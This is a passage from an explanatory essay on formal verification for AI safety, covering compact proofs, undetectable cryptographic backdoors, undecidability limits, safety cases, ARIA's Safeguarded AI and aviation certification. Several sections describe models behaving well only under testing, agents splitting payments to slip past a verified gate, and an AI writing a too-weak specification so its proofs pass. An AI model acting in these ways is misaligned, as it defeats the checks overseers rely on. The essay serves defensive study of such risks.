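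The main experiments, on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, produced meaningful limits for single layers but none for the whole model. Part of the error in the proof's approximations arises because several features act on the same neuron. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 80 percent, while the error in the description rose by about 20 percent. The larger share makes the proof's approximations more accurate, but still not accurate enough.

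*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes related work in which Hadad and colleagues use verifiers to find a small part of a network that provably behaves like the whole network over a region of inputs. Like compact proofs, this method has so far worked only on small models.

All these proofs also need a definition of success. A model that finds the largest of four numbers succeeds when it outputs that number. For a model trained on stories, the obvious measure is how well it predicts a fixed collection of text, but a model can predict text very well and still give dangerous advice.

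### Turning a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a much simpler kind of model for which computer scientists already have methods of analysis. It stores one matrix Mₜ for each token t, a starting vector ν and a final vector τ. The value it assigns to a text t₁…tₙ is the product

ν · Mₜ₁ · Mₜ₂ · … · Mₜₙ · τ.

The translation has two steps. Agarwal and colleagues first rewrite attention as a recurrent network, which can compute the weighted average from running totals as it reads the text. Because the weights depend on the last token, the network needs information about that token before it reads the first one.

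The second step is to build a table of the network's outputs for every possible beginning of a text paired with every possible ending. If a few patterns account for the whole table, a small automaton can reproduce it. Otherwise a small automaton can only approximate it, and the error depends on how much of the table those patterns leave out.

The obstacle is the size of the table, which has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each. The method also covers only a one-layer transformer, and Agarwal and colleagues have not run it on a real one.

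### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some researchers argue that certain guarantees are impossible in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can add a hidden backdoor to any machine learning model. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. A user who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find such an input.

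For some simple networks, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), these constructions are limited to networks with one hidden layer. Later work hid backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models, using a much heavier cryptographic tool.

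The 2022 theorems assume that the trainer is malicious and that standard cryptography is secure, and they rule out only efficient detection. The instant verifier in the thought experiment could forge signatures by brute force, but it would still need a query that distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary flaw. The hidden backdoors in simple networks let their owner change the output by slightly altering the input. Honestly trained networks also have adversarial examples, so finding one does not show that a network has a backdoor.

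A proof of local robustness, however, rules out any such trigger within the certified region, whoever trained the network. So no fast verifier can reliably prove robustness for honestly trained networks of the affected kind, because it would fail on the altered copies and thereby reveal which ones they were. Networks trained to be easy to verify can avoid this problem, at least for small changes to given inputs.

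A developer who trains a model in-house can also rule out a malicious trainer, but not necessarily an attacker who plants bad examples in the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes backdoors planted this way from cryptographic ones. It also cites 2025 work by Goldwasser and colleagues on removing backdoors without first detecting them.

### Limits from self-reference

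*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The proof covers systems that answer questions or reply "don't know". Such a system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

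In the simplest version of the proof, A always finishes its work, and the problem is to decide whether the following program halts:

1. Run A on this program's own code.
2. If A answers "it halts", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A answered "it halts", the program would loop forever, so an accurate A never gives this answer and the program halts. People who trust A can therefore conclude that the program halts, but A cannot give this correct answer. Similar arguments apply to whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, and to finite problems. For any time limit T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps, and people who trust A can prove this briefly, while A needs nearly T steps to reach an answer.

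The argument is compatible with a proof that A is accurate, and trust in A may come from such a proof. The theorem only implies that A will then fail on some problems that people can solve, and a system built for one task, such as advising pilots, does not need to solve them. People have the same weakness, since nobody can correctly predict a program that waits for their prediction and does the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior.

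The 2025 preprint *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* used "safe" for what its published version calls "accurate". "Accurate" is the better word because a system that never gives a wrong answer can still do harm, for example by correctly explaining how to make a poison.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues more broadly, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that no system can be both fully general and verifiably safe as it changes. The argument assumes that a general system can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. It then applies Rice's theorem, which states that if the functions computed by some programs have a given property and those computed by others do not, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to self-modification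 and shows that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next change will preserve safety. According to the argument, supervision by another AI does not solve the problem, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would need checking too.

Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works for every program, but a verifier can still prove particular programs safe and return "unknown" when it fails. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check any single fixed, finite system, though this may take an enormous amount of computation. A deployed language model with fixed weights is such a system. An agent that can run code, store files and retrain itself is much closer to the kind of system that the argument from Rice's theorem assumes.

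Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can evade any verifier that looks at its behaviour on only finitely many inputs, but is less convincing in treating this as a limit on every verifier that finishes. The limit applies to testing but not to a verifier that reads the weights, as the earlier proof that f ≤ 1 over the whole unit square shows.

Gumbau Mezquita also lists designs that avoid the main result, each with a drawback. A system may choose only from a small set of permitted changes to itself, which limits how it can improve, or it may stop after each change until a verifier has checked the new version, which takes time.

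Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also start from Rice's theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations that developers have proved to be aligned, and guaranteeing that every system halts. Developers do not build current language models this way. They train them by adjusting billions of weights, without proving anything about the result. The proposal also requires someone to write a "judge function" that captures human values and preferences.

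## What certificates could add to a safety case

A certificate proves one mathematical statement, but deciding whether to deploy a system requires judging whether it is safe enough. In defence, aerospace and several other industries, developers write a safety case so that others can review that judgement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics said that developers could follow the rules of the time without examining the safety of a whole system. Safety cases now inform decisions such as whether to build, buy or license a system.

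A safety case has a claim, some evidence and an argument that connects them. For a lift, the claim might be that the car will not fall with people inside. The evidence might be load tests on the cables and inspection records for the emergency brake. The argument is that the car falls only if the cables and the brake both fail, and that the evidence shows this is extremely unlikely. A reviewer can question the evidence, but also the argument, for instance by pointing out that a fire might damage the cables and the brake at once.

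*Safety cases for frontier AI* also reports the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. A mathematical proof could make this worse if reviewers trust the claim it supports as much as the proof itself.

### From a certificate to a claim about safety

Suppose a verifier has certified that N(x) satisfies Y for every x in X. To conclude that some hazard will not occur, a developer needs five premises:

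1. If the network's outputs satisfy Y, the network does not cause the hazard.
2. Every input that the network meets in use lies in X.
3. The network that runs is the one that the verifier checked.
4. The verifier's verdict is right.
5. Nothing else in the system causes the hazard.

Better verifiers and proof checkers strengthen premise 4 and do little for the others. Suppose a reviewer thinks that premises 1, 2 and 5 each have a 3 percent chance of being false, premise 3 a 0.5 percent chance, and premise 4 a 0.1 percent chance. The chance that at least one is false could then be as high as 9.6 percent, and a perfect proof checker would lower that maximum to 9.5 percent.

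How much the certificate is worth therefore depends mainly on the other premises.

### Whether the property rules out the hazard

The first premise failed for the ACAS Xu prototype, where rules about single decisions did not prevent aircraft collisions. A network outputs only a number or a label, and whether harm follows depends on what happens next.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes closing this gap with a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, so that the specification can refer to outcomes such as collisions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time on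 threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or would not happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to this kind of objection. One is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. This seems right, and it also makes the two activities less different than the talk suggests, because a good threat model is a large part of what a world model needs.

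They also point out that a proof can take the model's errors into account. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. The guarantee for that hour is about 96 percent if ε is one in a million, but under 3 percent if ε is one in ten thousand. The evidence for the value of ε has to come from outside the proof.

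Their boldest answer is that an AI system able to endanger humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a proof has to cover everything that might happen. The knowledge that lets a powerful AI plan well may also be stored in its weights in a form that nobody can inspect.

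A specification can be easier to write for the whole system than for the network alone. Nobody can formally define what it means for a network to recognise a pedestrian correctly in an image, but "the car never touches a pedestrian" is a statement about positions over time. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work that formalises the safety of self-driving cars at this level.

### Inputs that the set leaves out

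If the inputs are a few physical quantities, ordinary code can check before each run that they lie in X, and hand control to a backup if they don't. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitors in their outline of a self-driving car. With a monitor, the system tests the second premise as it runs instead of relying on a prediction that it will hold.

A monitor that checks whether inputs lie in the verified set X cannot detect a sensor reading that is false but plausible. Such a reading lies in X, and the network's response is correct for the reading but wrong for the real situation. Monitors are also much weaker for images and text, where the verified set leaves out most of what a camera or a user can produce.

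Where X covers the real inputs, a certificate can remain valid after changes that make test results unreliable. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing help, after which other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The test result may then no longer apply, but a proof that allows for every manoeuvre within stated limits on speed and distance still applies as long as other drivers stay within those limits.

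### The right network and the right verdict

A developer who certifies a small controller can check that the file on the device matches the file the verifier read. The device and the machine that ran the verifier can still round numbers differently, which matters mostly when someone has designed the network to exploit those differences.

The third premise is much harder for outsiders to check. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot see which weights produce the answers, so a proof supplied by the company could be about a different model. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann lists as an open problem how to give people who did not do the verification a reason to believe that the proof concerns the system they are using. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it, are one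 relevant technique, but Ammann says that adapting such techniques to this problem needs further work.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes hardware that refuses to run any program without a proof that it meets the hardware's specification. To stop dangerous AI this way, governments would have to impose the rule on every maker of sufficiently powerful chips. The hardware would also need protection. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the chips they run on.

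The fourth premise has the clearest remedies, since a verifier can write out a proof for a much simpler program to check. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark puts the size of a general proof checker at 300 lines of Python. Few neural network verifiers produce such proofs today, but closing this engineering gap doesn't require settling what "harm" means.

### Other routes to the same hazard

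The lift example shows how engineers usually defend the fifth premise. They draw a fault tree, which lists the combinations of failures that would lead to the hazard, and estimate how likely each combination is. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in a thousand uses, they fail together once in a million uses. But if the same fog blinds both, the chance of both failing may be close to one in a thousand.

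A certificate can make one branch of the tree very unlikely, provided that the branch doesn't share its weak points with the others. Formally verified software has a good record. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. That result concerns conventional code, for which someone can write a complete specification, and does not apply to a large neural network in the same vehicle.

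### Proofs about networks and proofs about programs

Much of the argument over "provably safe AI" is confusing because the participants mean proofs about different things. Tegmark and Omohundro say they do not expect to prove much about large neural networks, whose inner workings they find far too messy. The systems they want to deploy "will generally not be neural networks". Neural networks would instead discover algorithms, write them as ordinary code and find proofs that the code meets its specification. The result would be proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof that anyone can check before running it.

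They argue that a correct proof holds even against an opponent much cleverer than the people who rely on it, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They conclude that their plan is the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence. In his talk, Tegmark illustrates the plan with a brilliant researcher who invents a new algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station. People would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the researcher at the controls.

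Dalrymple and colleagues are more flexible. They define a "guaranteed safe" AI system as one with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that together give a quantitative guarantee. The proof may cover the AI system itself or only its output, such as a plan or a program, in which case the system can remain a black box. They also accept bounds on the probability of failure where a full proof is not achievable.

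*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales. World models run from none, through black-box simulators and models that human experts have audited, to models that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications run from none to one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Verifiers have eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. A complete verifier that certifies a network reaches the second-highest level. The field ranks much lower on the other two scales. A typical local robustness query has no world model, and its specification is a handwritten rule for one limited property.

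Hatfield-Dodds objects to each version separately. Hatfield-Dodds argues that proofs about weights are hopeless because even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for the tools, and because tools that treat rounded numbers as exact real numbers give irrelevant answers. Experience so far supports the objection about size for whole language models. The objection about rounding is too strong, since rounding rarely affects honestly trained networks at the usual tolerances. Neither objection applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, which would not deploy the networks.

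Hatfield-Dodds argues against using verified tools in place of general AI because explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is best, so people will keep using neural networks. A pure tool is also easy to turn into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and passing the answer to a robot. Tegmark responds to the first point by conjecturing that more intelligent networks can write out a larger share of their knowledge as code. Nobody has shown this for tasks such as recognising faces or holding a conversation.

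The two camps disagree most directly about DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines not to operate without a proof of safety, and they want design software to produce only molecules "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving something narrower, that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens. Software can check a sequence against a list, and engineers can verify that software, but the proof would not cover dangerous sequences that are not on the list.

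Other critics argue from engineering practice. Manufacturers of drones and cars would gain a great deal from a proof that their products never hurt anyone, and none of them has one. Engineers have proofs about software but only estimates about the physical world. Supporters answer that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones with verification in mind, and that with AI the work will soon take little effort. This answer works for software and for machines with a narrow job, but it does little for systems whose effects depend on how people react, because engineers can't design people's reactions.

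| Position | What the proof would be about | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Ordinary code and hardware, usually written by AI | The specification and the physical security of the hardware |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | An AI system or its outputs, relative to a world model | The world model and the specification |
| Hatfield-Dodds | Ordinary software, as one tool among several | Other safety work on the networks themselves |

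### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

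Both halves of the plan have changed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped its own machine-learning research because frontier models had improved faster than expected, so the abilities it wanted to develop were likely to arrive anyway. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that research into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

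In practice, the first target is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these connections used to run over dedicated wires and now use the internet. Later targets include hardware, energy systems and medical devices. The programme is due to end in 2027.

The plan still uses neural networks in two places. Some systems will contain a neural controller alongside a monitor and a backup. Others will use neural certificates, which are functions like the Lyapunov functions that show a controller is stable. An AI finds these certificates by training, and a verifier then checks them. Complete verifiers could do that checking for small systems, but most of the early work concerns proofs about ordinary software. That is a sensible place to start, but it is still some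 way from the original aim of a mathematical guarantee for powerful AI itself.

### What aviation asks for

Aviation regulators have had to be more specific, because companies want to install neural networks in aircraft and need to know what evidence will count. Certification of ordinary flight software relies on tracing each piece of code to a requirement and on tests that exercise all of it. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a Collins Aerospace presentation, explains why both methods fail for neural networks. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, and a handful of tests can run all the code without revealing how the network behaves on other inputs. Certification therefore still lacks evidence that training has not introduced unintended behaviour.

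The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins studied whether formal methods could supply evidence for certification. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, summarises the results. The test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, which maintenance crews use on the ground. This network is the source of the Collins benchmark in the verification competition. The study showed that formal methods can provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of EASA's certification objectives. It recommended no particular tool, and found that the methods needed further development before they could handle larger networks.

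*Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to a network that estimates braking distance. It analyses monotonicity, which matters for safety here because an estimate that gets shorter when conditions get worse could mislead a pilot. Monotonicity fits a safety case well because engineers can state it exactly and easily explain its connection to the hazard.

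Cofer also describes how engineers used the verifier Marabou on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that an aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The second finding may be more valuable for a safety case, since developers can use it to see what to fix.

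Cofer's proposal sorts networks by how serious a failure would be and how complex they are. If a failure would have only minor effects, developers could treat the network as a black box and test it. Functions up to the most critical level could use networks with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs, but developers would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Networks that process images could not yet meet that standard. The networks allowed in critical functions have few inputs, each with a meaning and a range, which closely matches the limits of complete verifiers.

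The official standard is late. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on machine learning in aircraft since 2019. In August 2025, they expected to publish their guidance, ED-324/ARP6983, in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Regulators are preparing their own rules. EASA has used a follow-up project on data, generalisation and robustness to support its rulemaking, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation. In the United States, Paul, Prince and colleagues have tried out another assurance method for the Federal Aviation Administration, on an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway.

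### A verified controller beside a large model

Developers can get a guarantee without verifying the large model if a small verified component stands between the model and the hazard. Cofer describes a flight demonstration with this structure. A neural network and a backup planner each propose a route around another aircraft, and a separate component predicts where both routes lead and selects one. The tests included a network that the engineers had deliberately made defective.

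A water tank shows what such an arrangement proves. A company lets a large AI model schedule a pump to save electricity, and the water level x must stay between 1 and 9 metres. In each ten-minute step, the pump adds u metres, from 0 to 0.4, and customers draw off d metres, from 0.1 to 0.3:

x⁺ = x + u − d

The backup controller is a network with two ReLU neurons:

π(x) = ReLU(0.4 − 0.1·ReLU(x − 3))

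It runs the pump at full power below 3 metres and switches it off above 7. The specification is that for every x from 1 to 9 and every permitted d, the next level also lies between 1 and 9. A complete verifier settles this with three cases:

| Level now | π(x) | Lowest next level | Highest next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.7 − 0.1x | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 to 9 | 0 | 6.7 | 8.9 |

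A gate, written as ordinary code, handles the large model's proposals. It accepts a pump setting u between 0 and 0.4 only if

1.3 − x ≤ u ≤ 9.1 − x,

and otherwise uses the backup. The first inequality keeps the next level at 1 metre or more even if demand is at its highest, and the second keeps it at 9 metres or less even if demand is at its lowest. So if the level starts in the permitted range, it stays there at every later step.

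The proof allows the large model to output any numbers, so it holds for a model of any size, even one whose outputs are aimed at flooding the building. The gate restricts the model only slightly, because between 1.3 and 8.7 metres it accepts every setting that the pump allows.

The five premises show where the guarantee could still fail. If a burst main raises the demand to 0.6, the level can fall from 1 metre to 0.8 even with the backup pumping at full power. If the sensor reads 0.2 metres too low, the gate can let the water rise to 9.2 metres. If the large model can reach the pump's controls over the company's network, or edit the limits in the gate, the proof no longer covers what controls the pump. The specification covers only the water level, so the model could still waste electricity or wear out the pump by switching it on and off at every step.

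In this example, the backup could just as well be a handwritten rule. A verifier for neural networks becomes useful when the backup has to be a trained network, as it might for a drone. Current tools can check small controllers of that kind in simplified models of flight.

The arrangement works because the large model can affect the tank only through a single number, whose effect is known. A chatbot's output is text, and the harm depends on what a reader does with it. A verified input filter in front of a chatbot would guarantee only the filter's labels on certain sets of inputs, and would not limit what the chatbot writes once a request gets through.

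An AI agent that acts through software is somewhere in between. Engineers can prove that a gate controlling the agent's actions never lets it write outside one folder or make a payment above £1,000. These proofs are about the gate's ordinary code, so they hold however large or opaque the agent is. But the agent could still move £10,000 in ten payments of £1,000, so the rule has to limit the total as well. A second agent with its own allowance could get around that limit too. Engineers can easily verify each fix once someone has thought of it.

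### Where proofs fit in safety cases for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that frontier models will often serve many users in open-ended ways, so the setting specified in a safety case may be very broad. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort possible arguments into four categories: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe. None requires a formal proof, but proofs could support some much better than others.

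Certificates fit control arguments best, because the evidence for control concerns things outside the model, such as permissions, isolated computers and gates like the one on the water tank. Many of these are ordinary software with a clearly defined function. A proof that a model cannot reach the internet except through one monitored channel would strengthen a control argument even if nobody understood the model. The argument would still need evidence, probably from tests, that the monitor recognises harmful traffic.

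In an inability argument, developers claim that the model lacks some dangerous skill, however people prompt it. A complete verifier cannot check this claim because the set of inputs is enormous and the skill has no formal definition. A trustworthiness argument depends on the model's goals, which nobody can yet express in terms of its weights. For both kinds of argument, developers have to rely on experiments and whatever evidence interpretability research can provide.

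Machine-checked proofs reduce the need for deference to AI advisers. If an adviser claims that a firewall has no way in and supplies a proof, people need to trust only the checker and the specification, rather than the adviser. This works only for questions that someone can state formally. On all others, people still have to trust the adviser's opinion.

Dalrymple and colleagues set a much higher standard. They wrote in 2024 that developers relied mainly on outside testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and that this could not rule out a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. They expected guarantees based on world models to become necessary as AI became able to help substantially with catastrophic misuse. Outside checks of any kind are still debated. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the UK House of Commons' Business,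 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed both independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release among the gaps to fill. Companies are unlikely to be required to provide proofs while they cannot yet be required to show their test results.

### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the main practical objection to formal verification was the amount of work it took. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort behind seL4 as "gargantuan", and Ammann says that the work of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. Supporters predicted that AI would change this, and it is doing so. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an AI system from OpenAI proved 56.5 percent of the theorems in MetaMath, a library of computer-checked mathematics, in 2020, and one from Meta proved 82.6 percent in 2022.

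Program verification has improved as well. Tegmark reported in his talk that AI systems had proved 96 percent of a set of existing programs correct, up from 68 percent a year before. When they had to write both the program and the proof from a specification, they succeeded in 27 percent of cases in the language Lean, 44 percent in Rust and 82 percent in Dafny. Current models can probably do better. The cost of verification is therefore a much weaker reason than it was to dismiss verified gates, firewalls or operating systems.

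The effect is smaller for neural networks. A proof about a program usually follows the programmer's reasons for expecting the program to work, and an AI can reconstruct those reasons. But a trained network may satisfy a property only because the property happens to hold in each of a huge number of separate cases. Some true properties probably have no short proof, though AI could still help find one where it exists. To produce the compact proofs about tiny transformers, researchers had to work out how each model functions, and AI agents might take over that kind of work.

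Mathematical claims are also unusually easy to specify. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. It can be stated exactly in one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. "The model never helps with a dangerous request" has no such short, exact statement and no agreed meaning, and writing proofs faster would not settle which requests are dangerous.

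Making proofs easier to produce may even make the specification more important. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple argues that a proof checker gives an AI system feedback that is hard to cheat, because the proof has to cover all cases, not only those in a test. This is true for a fixed specification, but if the same AI also drafts the specification, it can easily succeed by writing one that requires too little. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and the assumptions around them, and the programme funds tools to help people write and audit both. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of this step, with AI assisting them.

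AI systems could help substantially with writing specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that they could criticise a draft or find cases in which two candidates disagree. For the water tank, an AI might point out that the rule permits switching the pump on and off every ten minutes, or that it doesn't cover what should happen when the sensor fails. Engineers would recognise most such gaps immediately. For a rule about harmful advice, the AI might produce a thousand borderline conversations, but people would disagree about many of them. Even if the proof then took almost no work, the developers would still have to decide which answer to prove.
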